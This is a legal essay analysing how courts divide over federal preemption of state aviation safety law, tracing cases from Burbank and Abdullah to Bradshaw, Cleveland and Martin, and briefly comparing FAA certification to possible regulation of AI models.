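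The trial judge, whose opinion the appeals court praised, had put the distinction more simply. *Second Circuit Deepens Split with Third Circuit Over Aviation Safety Field Preemption* (Smith and Gallagher, 2019) quotes him as separating state laws that "directly affect aeronautical safety" from neutral laws of general application that affect safety only incidentally. This makes the second step very important. The *French* court treated any state law inside an occupied field as void, however harmless. The *Goodspeed* court kept that rule but decided whether a law is inside the field partly by how much it interferes with federal regulation, which is close to the test for conflict preemption. The court acknowledged in a footnote that the categories are "not rigidly distinct".

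Connecticut lost a lawsuit over a state law that limited the length of a runway. Tweed-New Haven Airport serves an area of more than a million people, and its 5,600-foot main runway is one of the shortest at any commercial airport in the country. In 2002 the FAA and the state approved a plan that included lengthening it, but in 2009 the state legislature limited the runway to its existing length. *Tweed-New Haven Airport Runway Litigation and CGS § 15-120j* (Miles, 2020) traces the law to an agreement with the same limit, made that year by New Haven, East Haven and the airport authority. The authority later sued to overturn the law.

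In *Tweed-New Haven Airport Authority v. Tong* (2019), the Second Circuit held that Connecticut's limit on the airport's runway length fell within the preempted field because of its "direct impact on air safety". American Airlines, the only airline at the airport, had to leave between four and nine seats empty, depending on the weather, to take off safely. Many common jets could not use the runway safely. The FAA was also far more involved with Tweed than with Goodspeed, since it certified the airport and controlled changes to its layout, including the runway's length. Connecticut argued that its law did not stop the airport from meeting any federal safety standard. The court replied that this argument addressed conflict preemption, but the case concerned field preemption.

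This reasoning depends heavily on a broad meaning of "safety". The flights that left Tweed were safe, because the airline flew them with fewer passengers. The law mainly limited the airport's traffic, and its purpose was to stop the airport from growing. The FAA's approval of the longer runway is a better reason for the result, since the state was blocking a project the FAA had reviewed and accepted. Day Pitney's *Federal Preemption Under the Federal Aviation Act* (2019) likewise considered the facts more compelling than those in *Goodspeed*. The Supreme Court refused to hear Connecticut's appeal in March 2020.

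### Drones and the edge of the field

Drones have tested these distinctions because they are aircraft under federal law but fly low over streets and backyards, where local governments are used to making the rules. In 2023 guidance, the FAA told states and cities that they may not regulate aviation safety or the efficient use of the airspace, but may generally make rules for other purposes, such as privacy or land use. A city can therefore have a say in where drones take off and land, but its rules are much more likely to be preempted if they set altitudes or flight paths. The guidance does not have the force of law, so courts have had to decide which rules are preempted.

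Newton, Massachusetts, required drone owners to register with the city and banned flights below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal trial judge struck down both rules. He declined to find that federal law occupied the whole field, because the FAA had allowed for some local regulation of drones. But the FAA generally kept small drones below 400 feet, so Newton's ban left them almost nowhere to fly. The judge held that the ban conflicted with Congress's aim of bringing drones into the national airspace.

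Texas also banned drone flights below 400 feet, but while Newton's ban covered the whole city, Texas's covered only sites the state had a security reason to protect, such as prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure. Journalists challenged the law, and in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024) the Fifth Circuit rejected their preemption claims. It too found that federal law left room for state regulation of drones, especially to protect privacy and critical infrastructure. A state law about where aircraft may fly can therefore survive a preemption challenge, at least for drones, which is hard to reconcile with the broadest statements in *French* and *Tweed*.

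## The view that federal law sets the standard of care

*Bradshaw*, the suit over the Mesa Airlines descent, combined a federal standard of care with a state remedy. Courts that combine the two this way hold the broad-field view, that federal law occupies the whole field of aviation safety. The leading decision is *Abdullah v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1999), a turbulence case from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands.

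### The injuries on Flight 1473

On August 28, 1991, the first officer of American Airlines Flight 1473, flying from New York to San Juan, Puerto Rico, noticed a weather system developing ahead. He turned on the seatbelt sign and told the flight attendants that the ride could get choppy in ten minutes. No one told the passengers to expect turbulence, and the pilot did not steer around the storm. The turbulence seriously injured several people, including some who were wearing their seatbelts.

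Four of them sued in the Virgin Islands, alleging that the crew should have avoided the storm or given them enough warning to protect themselves. In August 1995 a jury in St. Croix found American liable, placed no blame on the passengers, and awarded more than $2 million in total. The judge had told the jurors to apply a standard of care from the territory's common law. After the verdict, American argued that the Aviation Act had displaced that standard. In 1997 the judge agreed, set the verdict aside, and ordered a new trial. A New York judge had rejected the same argument from American a year earlier, in related litigation.

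At the passengers' request, the Third Circuit took up the question before any new trial. It held that federal law displaces state and territorial standards of care for air safety but leaves damages to the states and territories. It also thought the trial judge had defined the federal standard too narrowly. It told him to reinstate the verdict, which the passengers had won under territorial law, if the evidence and jury instructions from the first trial were consistent with the federal standard as the appeals court now defined it.

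### From particular rules to a whole field

The Third Circuit began its argument with the history of the 1958 Act. A House committee had printed a letter from the chairman of the Airways Modernization Board, who wanted "one agency of government, and one agency alone" to issue safety rules. The letter is weak evidence about state law, because the chairman could have been worried only about overlapping federal agencies. A Senate committee had written that aviation was "subject to little or no regulation by States or local authorities". That committee mentioned the states, but it was describing who regulated the industry in 1958, and it did not address the negligence suits that passengers could already bring in state courts.

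The court next reasoned from earlier cases, which had held that federal law controlled particular matters such as pilot qualifications, aircraft noise and the use of the airspace. The judges thought it would be "illogical" for federal law to govern who may be a pilot but not how pilots use the skill they are licensed for. This is the most persuasive part of the opinion, at least for direct regulation. If Rhode Island may not add to the qualifications of an airline pilot, it would be strange to let the state tell the pilot how to fly through a storm. The inference is less certain for damages suits, where a jury decides who should pay for one flight that has already gone wrong.

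Several courts had refused to displace state standards, some because they read the statute's phrase "minimum standards" as a floor that states may exceed. The Third Circuit replied that the FAA had left no gap for states to fill, because its general ban on careless or reckless flying covers whatever its specific rules do not.

Other courts had reasoned that Congress must have left safety to the states, since the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 expressly preempted only state laws about prices, routes and services. The Third Circuit thought it risky to infer what Congress meant in 1958 from a statute it passed 20 years later for a different purpose. The 1978 clause stops states from interfering with competition between airlines, and airlines may not compete by being less safe.

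The court agreed that the savings clause and the insurance requirement both preserve compensation for injured people, but held that claimants must first show a breach of the federal standard. The Third Circuit had already divided claims this way in lawsuits over the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which federal law set the standard of care but did not automatically control causation and damages.

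The opinion is least convincing on the presumption against preemption. The judges quoted the presumption at the outset but later declined to consider the states' traditional power over safety because they had already found the field preempted. The presumption is supposed to make that finding harder to reach, so they should have applied it first.

### How the general rule fills gaps

*Abdullah* depends on the careless-or-reckless rule. No agency can write a rule for every mistake a crew might make, so without this general rule, a court that displaced state negligence standards would often have no federal standard to apply instead. Under *Abdullah*, a jury considers any specific FAA rule that applies, but it must also decide whether the crew's conduct as a whole was careless or reckless.

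On Flight 1473, the specific rules required the seatbelt sign to be on whenever the captain thought it necessary, and passengers to fasten their belts while it was lit. The crew had turned on the sign, but a jury could still find them careless for warning the flight attendants and not the passengers, and it could hear expert witnesses on that question. The seatbelt rules would also help the jury decide whether passengers who had not buckled up were partly to blame for their injuries.

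The Third Circuit saw no need to exclude evidence about "reasonable" care either, as long as it was compatible with avoiding carelessness or recklessness. The federal standard therefore looks much like ordinary negligence, which also tests whether someone was careless. The federal standard differs more from a stricter duty like Oklahoma's.

### Warnings about blood clots

Two later appeals courts adopted exclusive federal standards for passenger warnings but left out this flexibility. Milton Witty alleged that he developed deep vein thrombosis on a Delta flight from Monroe, Louisiana, to Hartford, Connecticut. This is a blood clot, usually in the leg, that can be very dangerous if it travels to the lungs or brain. He complained that Delta gave him too little legroom and did not warn him of the risk.

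The Fifth Circuit rejected both the legroom claim and the warning claim in *Witty v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* (2004). It held that the Airline Deregulation Act expressly preempted the legroom claim because more legroom would mean fewer seats and higher fares. It held that the Federal Aviation Act impliedly preempted the warning claim. FAA rules specify when the seatbelt sign must be on, where "no smoking" placards go, and what crews must tell passengers in safety briefings. None requires a warning about blood clots, and the court held that states may not add one.

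The Fifth Circuit thought that a state warning would interfere with the federal ones. Passengers pay less attention to each warning as the number grows, and an FAA circular told airlines to put only essential information on safety cards. A clot warning would also encourage people to get up and move around, while the FAA recommended wearing a seatbelt at all times because of turbulence, which killed three people and seriously injured 80 from 1981 through 1997. These are good reasons to let a single body decide what passengers hear, but they are weaker proof of a legal conflict, because the FAA gave this advice in a circular and on its website, neither of which has the force of law.

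The judges said they were deciding the case narrowly. They expressed no view on warnings in an emergency and did not decide whether a passenger could recover state damages even when an airline had broken a federal warning rule. But they held that any such claim must rest at least on "a violation of federally mandated warnings". They had quoted the careless-or-reckless rule earlier in the opinion, but it did not help Witty's claim.

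The Ninth Circuit's *Montalvo v. Spirit Airlines* (2007) involved similar claims under California law on behalf of fourteen people, some of whom had died. The plaintiffs said that airlines knew long flights could cause clots and could have advised passengers to walk around the cabin, exercise their legs or wear special stockings. The court adopted *Abdullah*, held that federal law occupies the entire field of aviation safety, and dismissed the warning claims because no federal rule required a warning about clots.

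This result is hard to reconcile with *Abdullah*. The Third Circuit cited no specific rule requiring a crew to announce turbulence, but it accepted that the crew's silence might have been careless. The Ninth Circuit never considered whether an airline's silence about clots might be careless too. Perhaps a crew deciding what to say about a storm is operating an aircraft, while an airline deciding what to print on a safety card is not, but the judges did not draw that distinction. If they had, they would have had to explain why federal law displaces state standards for safety cards when its own general standard does not cover them.

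The passengers in *Montalvo* also alleged that the cramped seating was unsafe. If federal law occupied all of aviation safety, that claim should apparently have failed too. But the court considered it only under the Airline Deregulation Act, and sent it back to the trial judge because the airlines had produced no evidence that roomier seating would significantly raise fares. The Ninth Circuit (2009) later read *Montalvo* more narrowly.

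### The gyroscope maker

Between those two decisions, another appeals court applied *Abdullah* to a manufacturer. On the night of June 14, 1999, a helicopter with two pilots and two medical technicians took off in heavy fog and crashed near Jackson, Kentucky, killing all four. Nineteen seconds before impact, the pilot Donald Greene said, "I think my gyro just quit". His widow sued B.F. Goodrich, which had made the gyroscopes that measured the helicopter's tilt for the pilots' main instruments. She argued that Goodrich should have warned users about defects, and her expert criticized the company for having no central database of malfunctions.

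In *Greene v. B.F. Goodrich Avionics Systems, Inc.* (2005), the plaintiff claimed that Goodrich had failed to give a warning, but she did not allege that it had violated any federal rule. The Sixth Circuit majority agreed with the reasoning of *Abdullah* and held that federal law preempted the claim. Judge Cole dissented on this point. He read *Abdullah* as a decision about pilots and flight crews, whose duties the FAA had spelled out. He found no federal regulation that set the standard for a company in Goodrich's position, and no reason why a stricter state duty would frustrate federal law.

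Judge Cole's argument is stronger than the majority's. Goodrich was not operating an aircraft, so the careless-or-reckless rule did not apply to it, and the majority removed the state standard without identifying a federal one to replace it. The Third Circuit later held that aircraft design is outside the preempted field, as Corwin notes.

The Sixth Circuit also applied state law to part of the case. Greene's widow had won a jury verdict on a separate claim that the gyroscope had a manufacturing defect. The judges overturned the verdict under Kentucky's product liability law because she had not proved a defect, and they never discussed whether federal law had displaced that law.

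*Abdullah* has less support than the number of courts following it suggests. The Sixth Circuit agreed in a few sentences, and neither it nor the Ninth Circuit discussed the savings clause. Most of the reasoning on the hardest question, how to preserve a state remedy while replacing the state standard, comes from *Abdullah* itself.

### The argument from uniformity

*Montalvo* contains the most detailed defense of a single national standard. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that, without preemption, each state could require any announcement it liked on planes that landed or took off there, and each jury could hold an airline liable for omitting a warning the jury considered reasonable. Whether an airline had warned passengers adequately would depend on where each passenger sued. The court borrowed the First Circuit's description of a "crazyquilt" of state laws and its example of a flight from Providence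 to Baltimore to Miami.

The worry is realistic. The passengers in *Bradshaw* relied on an Oklahoma statute, although their flight neither left from Oklahoma nor was bound for it. A captain descending after a loss of cabin pressure has to choose one course of action for everyone on board, and cannot know which state's law a jury will later apply.

However, truck drivers also cross state lines, and they answer to state juries. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that aviation is different because it needs more national coordination than any other form of public transportation and poses greater risks. It cited the Senate committee's 1958 remark that aviation was the only transportation industry operating "almost wholly within federal jurisdiction". These reasons support uniform air traffic rules better than a uniform standard for everything that happens to a passenger. Planes could collide if they followed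 different altitude rules, but airlines can give different advice about leg exercises without endangering each other.

A single standard also does not guarantee consistent verdicts. Juries in St. Croix and Tulsa may disagree about whether a crew was careless, even when a judge reads them the same federal rule. Uniformity is most useful where the FAA has made a specific decision, such as what a safety briefing must contain, because an airline then knows in advance what it must do. Where a court has to use the general rule, uniformity helps less, mainly by preventing states from applying a stricter test, such as Oklahoma's "utmost care".

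### Why the airlines won in *Bradshaw*

*Bradshaw* shows the difference that makes. The Tenth Circuit traced the Mesa jet's loss of cabin pressure to a faulty controller, which made a duct in the pressurization system close automatically to protect the aircraft. The oxygen masks dropped. The first officer found the checklists while Captain Omar Aquino flew the descent and reported the emergency to air traffic control. Aquino spoke to the passengers only when the plane had reached 10,000 feet and he was sure the descent was under control.

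Under Oklahoma's duty of "utmost care and diligence", a jury might have decided that the captain could have taken a few seconds to make an announcement, or leveled off higher. Under the federal rule, the passengers needed evidence that he had been careless or reckless, and they had none. No FAA rule required him to speak to them before dealing with the emergency. The crew followed procedures both the FAA and the manufacturer, Bombardier, had approved. The airlines' expert testified that a crew should immediately descend to a height at which people can breathe without extra oxygen, usually below 10,000 feet. The passengers had no expert to contradict this.

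They also complained that American Airlines, for which Mesa was flying the route, had not sent medical staff to meet the plane. That claim failed because American had not operated the flight, no regulation required medical staff, and neither passenger had reported an injury or asked for help after landing.

Following an approved checklist did not give the airlines automatic immunity. The trial judge considered whether they had broken a specific regulation or had otherwise acted carelessly or recklessly. There was no evidence of either, so a jury had nothing to decide. A passenger could presumably still win by showing that a crew had misread the checklist, or that following it was careless in the circumstances.

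The Tenth Circuit mostly adopted the reasoning of *Abdullah*, but added that the FAA would have little reason to define a federal standard of care unless it meant to displace competing state standards. This is not a strong argument, because the FAA can also enforce its standard by fining careless pilots or suspending their certificates, whatever standard a jury applies in a damages suit. The majority also rejected Judge Eid's view that the savings clause preserved the whole state claim, including its standard of care.

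The case was a poor test of how the federal standard works when the facts are in dispute. The passengers' lawyers took no sworn testimony, even from the captain, and their complaint never cited the careless-or-reckless rule. On appeal they argued mostly about the Airline Deregulation Act, on which the trial judge had not relied, and defended Oklahoma's standard in a single paragraph. The judges admitted that it was "a stretch" to treat the issue as raised, but they decided it anyway, and their ruling now binds federal trial courts in six states. The passengers do not appear to have sought a rehearing or Supreme Court review.

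### What an injured passenger has to prove

The broad-field view makes it harder for a passenger to win. In most of the states whose law it displaces, a jury would usually decide whether the airline had been careful enough. The passenger must now show that the airline violated federal law, which often means finding a regulation that applies to the accident and an expert who can explain how the crew broke it. Passengers who cannot do so may lose before trial. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment for Airline* describes how a passenger lost this way in *Kropp v. United Airlines*, about 15 years after *Montalvo*, by failing to establish a violation of the federal aviation regulations.

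Defenders of the view can reply that the careless-or-reckless rule is itself a federal regulation, so a passenger hurt by careless flying can always point to a violation. This reply works when a court follows *Abdullah* closely and the mistake was the crew's. A jury that believed the crew of Flight 1473 should have warned the passengers could probably have found them careless under either standard. The view most disadvantages people who could prove only that an airline fell short of "utmost" care.

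The reply does not help the passengers with blood clots, because the Fifth and Ninth Circuits required a specific federal warning rule. It also does not help the pilot's widow who blames a manufacturer. In these cases federal law removed the state standard without replacing it with a general federal duty. If the FAA had never considered a danger, or had considered it and done nothing, the injured person had no claim for failure to warn.

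Courts elsewhere still disagree about how far the federal standard extends. View from the Wing's *Where Does Federal Law End On An Airline Trip* reports that a passenger sued JetBlue in June 2025 over an incident during deplaning. The passenger relied on Illinois's "highest degree of care" standard. JetBlue argued that the careless-or-reckless rule applied because federal regulations already govern where flight attendants must be while passengers leave the plane. The airline failed to get the state claims dismissed.

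## The view that state negligence law applies in full

Judge Eid, who dissented in part in *Bradshaw*, thought her court had already decided the question in the passengers' favor 31 years earlier. She took the savings-clause view, under which an injured person keeps the whole state claim, including the state's own standard of care, unless that standard conflicts with a particular federal rule. An airline or manufacturer could therefore meet every FAA requirement and still lose before a jury.

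### The van on the runway

The earlier decision arose from an attempt to film a television commercial. On July 8, 1983, Edward Cleveland tried to take off from a small airport in Los Lunas, New Mexico, in a Piper Super Cub that was towing a glider. An FAA-certified mechanic had helped him remove the front pilot's seat, and he had installed a camera in its place, so he was flying from the rear seat. The airport's owner thought the operation was unsafe and had parked a van on the runway to stop it. The plane hit the van, and Cleveland's head struck the camera, causing severe brain injuries.

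His wife sued Piper on his behalf, arguing that the company should have given a pilot in the rear seat a better forward view and a shoulder harness. In 1986 a jury returned a verdict of $2.5 million, which the judge cut to about $1 million to reflect Piper's share of the blame. Piper won a new trial because the verdict form had not let the jurors divide the blame among everyone who might have contributed. It then argued for the first time that the Aviation Act barred the suit. The federal government filed a brief supporting the company.

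In *Cleveland v. Piper Aircraft Corporation* (1993), the Tenth Circuit rejected Piper's argument that the Federal Aviation Act preempted state design claims. The judges relied mainly on the savings clause, still in its 1958 wording, under which nothing in the Act would "in any way abridge or alter" the remedies then existing. By the late 1950s many states held manufacturers liable for defective designs, and courts had already applied that liability to plane crashes. The judges concluded that Congress had left such claims in place.

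The Tenth Circuit found further support in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, whose preemption clause covers the economics of air travel but not its safety. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a 1992 case about cigarette warnings, the Supreme Court had reasoned that when Congress specifies how far a statute preempts state law, it implies that matters beyond that limit are not preempted. The Tenth Circuit therefore inferred that Congress had left state safety law in place.

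The government pointed to the Act's declaration of "complete and exclusive national sovereignty" over the airspace. The judges replied that Congress had written those words to keep out foreign military planes. They dismissed the argument too quickly, since Justice Douglas had opened his reasoning in *Burbank* with the same declaration.

The judges were more persuasive about what FAA approval means. A manufacturer does the tests and inspections to show that its design meets federal rules, and the FAA spot-checks the work. Some of the people who examine aircraft for the FAA work for the manufacturer. Robb (2021), in *The Resounding Retreat From Preemption in Aviation*, makes a similar point about the Boeing 737 Max, whose crashes in 2018 and 2019 led Congress to tighten certification. Robb represents crash victims and regards federal standards as a floor that has proved too low. The crashes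 are a good reason to want juries to examine designs that the FAA has approved, but they are not evidence of what Congress intended in 1958.

### When a federal rule still prevails

Under the savings-clause view, federal law still overrides state law where the two conflict. Piper also argued that the claims conflicted with specific FAA rules, and the Tenth Circuit checked each alleged conflict. The visibility rule required only that a pilot's view be clear and wide enough for safe operation, and Cleveland's side had evidence that Piper could have improved the view by raising the rear seat. When the FAA approved the Super Cub, its rules neither required nor prohibited a rear shoulder harness. Piper could therefore have complied with both federal and state law.

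Piper compared itself to carmakers. A federal rule let them choose among three kinds of restraint, and courts had dismissed suits that would in effect have made air bags compulsory. The FAA had given aircraft manufacturers a similar choice of three safety options, including a shoulder harness, but only for designs approved from September 1969 onward. The judges thought this choice raised "a closer question", but they did not have to answer it because the Super Cub had been approved years earlier. The same claim about a newer plane would have been harder to win.

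In *Piper Aircraft Corp. v. Cleveland* (1993), a short order, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Even some critics of the result accepted at the time that it followed from the statute. Shea (1995), in *Solving America's General Aviation Crisis*, complained that jurors with no engineering training were second-guessing FAA experts. He wanted compliance with federal design rules to defeat nearly all design suits, but thought Congress would have to amend the Act to achieve this.

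Shea was writing as the American small-aircraft industry collapsed. Manufacturers built more than 18,000 planes in 1978 and fewer than 900 in 1991. Piper's output fell from 5,200 to 85, and it filed for bankruptcy. The decline explains why manufacturers kept pressing the preemption argument after they lost *Cleveland*, though these figures do not establish that lawsuits caused it.

### What happened to the inference from the 1978 clause

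A dispute about truck brakes soon made the inference from the Airline Deregulation Act much weaker. In two Georgia accidents, tractor-trailers without antilock brakes jackknifed into oncoming traffic. One accident left Ben Myrick paraplegic and brain damaged, and the other killed Grace Lindsey. The manufacturers argued that federal vehicle-safety law implicitly preempted the resulting claims. The plaintiffs replied that courts could not infer any further preemption because the statute already had an express preemption clause.

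In *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Justice Thomas called "without merit" the argument that an express preemption clause rules out implied preemption. He wrote that such a clause supports an inference that Congress meant to preempt nothing more, but does not establish a rule to that effect. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court added that implied preemption remains possible even when a statute has both an express preemption clause and a savings clause, as the National Academies note. In *O'Donnell* (2010), the Tenth Circuit cited *Geier* and concluded that the Supreme Court appeared to have rejected this part of *Cleveland*.

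But *Cleveland* had used the 1978 clause only to "bolster" what it had already concluded from the savings clause. *Geier* weakened that main argument less, because it involved a suit that conflicted with a federal air-bag rule, and state law must yield to a conflicting federal rule even under the savings-clause view.

The victims in *Myrick* won because a court had suspended the federal braking standard, leaving nothing for state law to conflict with. The Court held that "the absence of a federal standard cannot implicitly extinguish state common law". That seems to help someone like Cleveland, whose complaint concerned a harness that no federal rule mentioned. However, the Court distinguished an earlier case in which Congress had meant to give the federal government all authority over a subject. Where Congress has done that, an agency's decision not to regulate can displace state law too.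 Courts disagree about whether air safety is such a subject.

### Judge Eid's dissent

In *Bradshaw*, Eid first argued that *Cleveland* still bound the court whenever a passenger sued under state common law, because one three-judge panel of the Tenth Circuit cannot overrule another. *O'Donnell* had discarded the inference from the 1978 clause because of later Supreme Court decisions, but it had left *Cleveland*'s reading of the savings clause alone, since the dispute over New Mexico's liquor rules involved no damages claim.

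The majority replied that *Cleveland* had not decided whether the federal rule on careless or reckless flying replaces a state standard. That distinction is fair, because the suit in *Cleveland* was over a design. But the majority also cited both *Cleveland* and *O'Donnell* as establishing that federal law preempts the field of aviation safety, subject to the savings clause. *Cleveland* had concluded the opposite, that Congress had shown no clear intention to occupy the field "to the exclusion of state common law".

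Eid's larger argument was that the word "remedy" covers the entire state claim, because whether a person can recover damages depends on what they have to prove. A passenger who can prove only a breach of Oklahoma's "utmost care" standard recovers nothing if a court applies the federal standard instead. Eid reasoned that federal remedies are not "in addition to" state ones if federal law takes a state remedy away.

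She would have let a jury decide all three of the passengers' complaints, about the late announcement, the low descent and the lack of medical staff. In every Oklahoma case she found under the statute, the claim had reached a jury. She saw no conflict, because no federal standard forbade anything that Oklahoma law might require. That conclusion needed more argument, at least on the descent, because the crew had followed an emergency procedure that the FAA had approved, and a verdict that the captain should have stopped higher might have contradicted it.

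Passengers can still sue over careless or reckless flying, so Eid exaggerated when she wrote that the ruling "marks the end for common law claims involving aviation security" in her circuit. The majority's holding concerns the operation of aircraft, so a design claim like Cleveland's can presumably still go ahead under state standards. The ruling did end the stricter kind of claim that the *Bradshaw* passengers had brought.

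### The majority's replies

The Tenth Circuit majority rejected Eid's reading. It argued that the plain meaning of "remedies" does not reach as far as she claimed and that the damages remedy survives even if the state standard does not. It added that other federal appeals courts read the clause as the majority did and that her reading risked a split among them. Eid answered that a possible split is no reason to ignore clear words in a statute.

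The majority's second reply, that the FAA's standard would have little purpose unless it displaced the states' standards, was weak. The related point that federal law gives passengers no negligence claim of their own helps the majority more, because it explains why the savings clause is still needed under the majority's reading. Without the clause, a court might conclude that federal law had displaced state damages along with state standards.

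Eid accused the majority of following its own policy preference for uniformity. The majority responded that the preference was Congress's, but the words it quoted as evidence come from *Burbank*, which was not a damages suit.

The majority also criticized her for barely discussing *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state damages suit despite exclusive federal control of nuclear safety. *Cleveland* had cited *Silkwood* while allowing a claim that kept its state standard, so *Silkwood* alone does not show that a state claim can be separated from its state standard.

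### Testing the two readings against the clause

Neither opinion closely compares the two versions of the savings clause, and they point in somewhat different directions.

| | 1958 wording | 1994 wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the clause preserves | Remedies "now existing at common law or by statute" | "any other remedies provided by law" |
| What is added to them | "the provisions of this Act" | "A remedy under this part" |
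| Ban on changing them | Nothing in the Act may "abridge or alter" them | None stated |

The older wording favors Eid. In 1958 an injured passenger's remedy was damages for breach of whatever duty the state imposed, and a court that keeps the damages but makes them harder to win has altered that remedy. The clause also covered remedies existing "by statute", and Oklahoma's statutory rule for those who carry passengers is more than a century old, though Eid acknowledged that no court had ever applied it to an airline. The 1958 clause also made all of the Act's "provisions" additional to existing remedies. Because those provisions include the power to write safety standards, the natural reading is that federal standards would operate alongside state claims without replacing any part of them.

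The current wording is easier to reconcile with the majority's view. It compares one remedy with another, and could mean only that having a federal remedy does not take away a claimant's state remedy. "Provided by law" is also weaker than "now existing". If federal law has displaced Oklahoma's duty, then arguably the law no longer provides a remedy for breaching it. Eid thought that the new wording might look broader at first glance. She also misdated the change, which Congress made in 1994, to a year before *O'Donnell*. The error does not affect her argument, which relies on Congress's statement that it was making no substantive change. That statement means the older wording should prevail where the two versions differ.

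The majority did not make its best textual argument, which is that the Aviation Act's clause preserves "remedies", and lawyers ordinarily distinguish a remedy from the duty whose breach gives rise to it. Congress also knew how to preserve more than remedies. The 1966 vehicle-safety statute at issue in *Myrick* provides that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from "any liability under common law", which clearly covers a company that obeyed every federal rule but fell short of a state's standard of care. The Aviation Act's clause covers such a company only if "remedies" includes the standard. Eid's reading is still the better one, mainly because of the words "abridge or alter", but she was wrong to call the clause "unambiguous".

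### A seaplane seat and a carburetor float

Two other courts reached results like *Cleveland*'s, but neither relied mainly on the savings clause. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Lake Aircraft, Inc.* (1993), William Dee was the only passenger in an amphibious plane that hit a rock bank while taking off from a lake. The pilot's seat was designed to absorb the force of a crash, but Dee's was solid metal, and he suffered the worse injuries. Federal rules allowed energy-absorbing seats but did not require them, and the trial judge ruled against him because he had no evidence that his seat broke a federal standard.

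The appeals court revived Dee's claim. It quoted the savings clause but decided the case on the 1978 preemption clause and *Cipollone*, reasoning that seat design has nothing to do with an airline's rates, routes or services. It noted that the Supreme Court had called the savings clause a "relic" of the period before deregulation. The judges said they would often follow another circuit even if they had some doubts, and saw no need to repeat the reasoning in *Cleveland*.

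*Myrick* came from the same appeals court, and in deciding it two years later the Supreme Court corrected the reading of *Cipollone* on which Dee had won. His case therefore supports the savings-clause view less strongly than its result suggests. Trial judges still find these decisions persuasive, however. The law firm Kreindler, which opposed the manufacturer Cessna in one such suit, reports that the court found the reasoning in *Cleveland* and *Public Health Trust* "more sound" than that of the Third and Sixth Circuits.

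The Washington Supreme Court's *Estate of Becker v. Avco Corporation* (2017) concerned a 2008 small-plane crash near McMurray, Washington, that killed the pilot and two passengers, including Virgil Becker, a retired doctor. Investigators found that fuel had filled one chamber of a carburetor float, which helps control the flow of fuel. That can flood the engine and make it stall. Becker's estate blamed a bad weld by Forward Technology Industries, a company that mostly made plastic-welding machines but had also welded more than 30,000 of these floats.

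The trial judge dismissed the claim, and a lower appeals court agreed, listing 12 federal regulations on engines and their fuel systems. The state's highest court reversed, holding that these rules were not pervasive enough to displace state product-liability law, especially as Congress had told the FAA to set "minimum standards". It followed a 2016 Third Circuit decision that had exempted design and manufacturing claims from *Abdullah* without abandoning it. *Becker* is therefore closer to the limited-field view, which confines federal law to the aviation activities that the FAA regulates closely, than to Eid's position.

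The Washington court also looked at what Congress had done since 1958. In 1989 and 1993 Congress considered bills that would have preempted state liability for accidents involving small private aircraft, but passed neither. In 1994 it passed a much narrower law, which bars suits over aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Robb argues that this time limit would be pointless if federal law had already displaced state design claims. The limit is good evidence that Congress in 1994 believed the suits were permitted, but weaker evidence of what an earlier Congress had meant. The Washington court was less convincing when it treated the 1994 savings clause as a new effort to protect state law, because Congress had only reworded a protection that was already 36 years old.

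*Becker* has had some influence outside product liability. Lane Powell's *Washington Court Finds Port District Liable for Workers Severe Injuries at Airport* describes a 2017 state appeal in which the court looked to *Becker* in holding that federal aviation law did not bar an injured worker's suit over safety at Seattle's airport.

### Why the view protects only damages suits

The savings clause preserves remedies, so it gives little support to a curfew or a state licensing rule. *Cleveland* distinguished *Burbank* and *French* partly because neither involved the kind of claim the clause protects. *Eid* likewise accepted *O'Donnell*'s holding that federal law displaces state air safety regulations. A judge can therefore let an Oklahoma jury apply Oklahoma's standard of care while also holding that Oklahoma may not issue safety rules for airlines.

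*Cleveland*'s other arguments went beyond this boundary, because they would have protected state safety regulations as much as damages suits. One was that Congress had preempted only state laws on rates, routes and services. Another was that "minimum standards" invite states to add stricter ones. *Myrick* and *Geier* weakened the inference from the 1978 clause, which left the savings-clause view with a narrower claim that is easier to reconcile with *Burbank*.

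The boundary can still produce odd results. Under the dissent's approach in *Bradshaw*, a Tulsa jury could have made Mesa pay damages because its captain waited too long to speak to the passengers, even though, under *O'Donnell*, federal law would have preempted an Oklahoma statute requiring captains to speak sooner.

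## The view that the federal field covers only closely regulated activities

A third group of courts takes the limited-field view. They apply federal standards when the injury came from an activity that federal rules regulate closely, such as flying the plane, and state standards otherwise. This usually leaves the design of aircraft and engines to state law. These decisions are especially relevant to AI because an FAA-style AI agency would review a new model much as the FAA reviews a new engine.

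### Stairs with one handrail

A pregnant woman fell from the stairs of a Midwest Express plane, injuring herself and her fetus. The stairs had only one handrail, and no federal rule required a second. The airline settled with her for $8 million and tried to recover the money from the manufacturer, Fairchild Dornier. Relying on *Montalvo*, the blood-clot decision, the manufacturer argued that federal law had displaced all passenger injury claims except those based on a breach of a specific federal rule.

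In the Ninth Circuit's *Martin v. Midwest Express Holdings, Inc.* (2009), Chief Judge Kozinski rejected this argument and read *Montalvo* as a decision about passenger warnings, which the FAA had meant to regulate completely. The agency's only rule on aircraft stairs was that their design must not block the emergency exits, so it did not prohibit stairs that tended to ice over or collapse under a passenger's weight. Kozinski concluded that "pervasive regulations" in an area displace state claims there, and that otherwise the state standard of care usually still applies. This also explains why the *Montalvo* court had not dismissed the claim about cramped seats.

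The manufacturer's better argument was that the FAA had approved the whole plane, including the stairs. The agency certifies a design only after finding that no feature makes it unsafe. Kozinski replied that the agency used its general safety provisions mainly for novel components that its specific rules had not foreseen, and that certifying ordinary components just meant applying those rules. He saw no sign that the FAA closely regulated every part of a plane. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agency that tested whether models help people make weapons and then certified them as safe. Its certificate would probably not displace a state claim about another harm that the agency had never examined.

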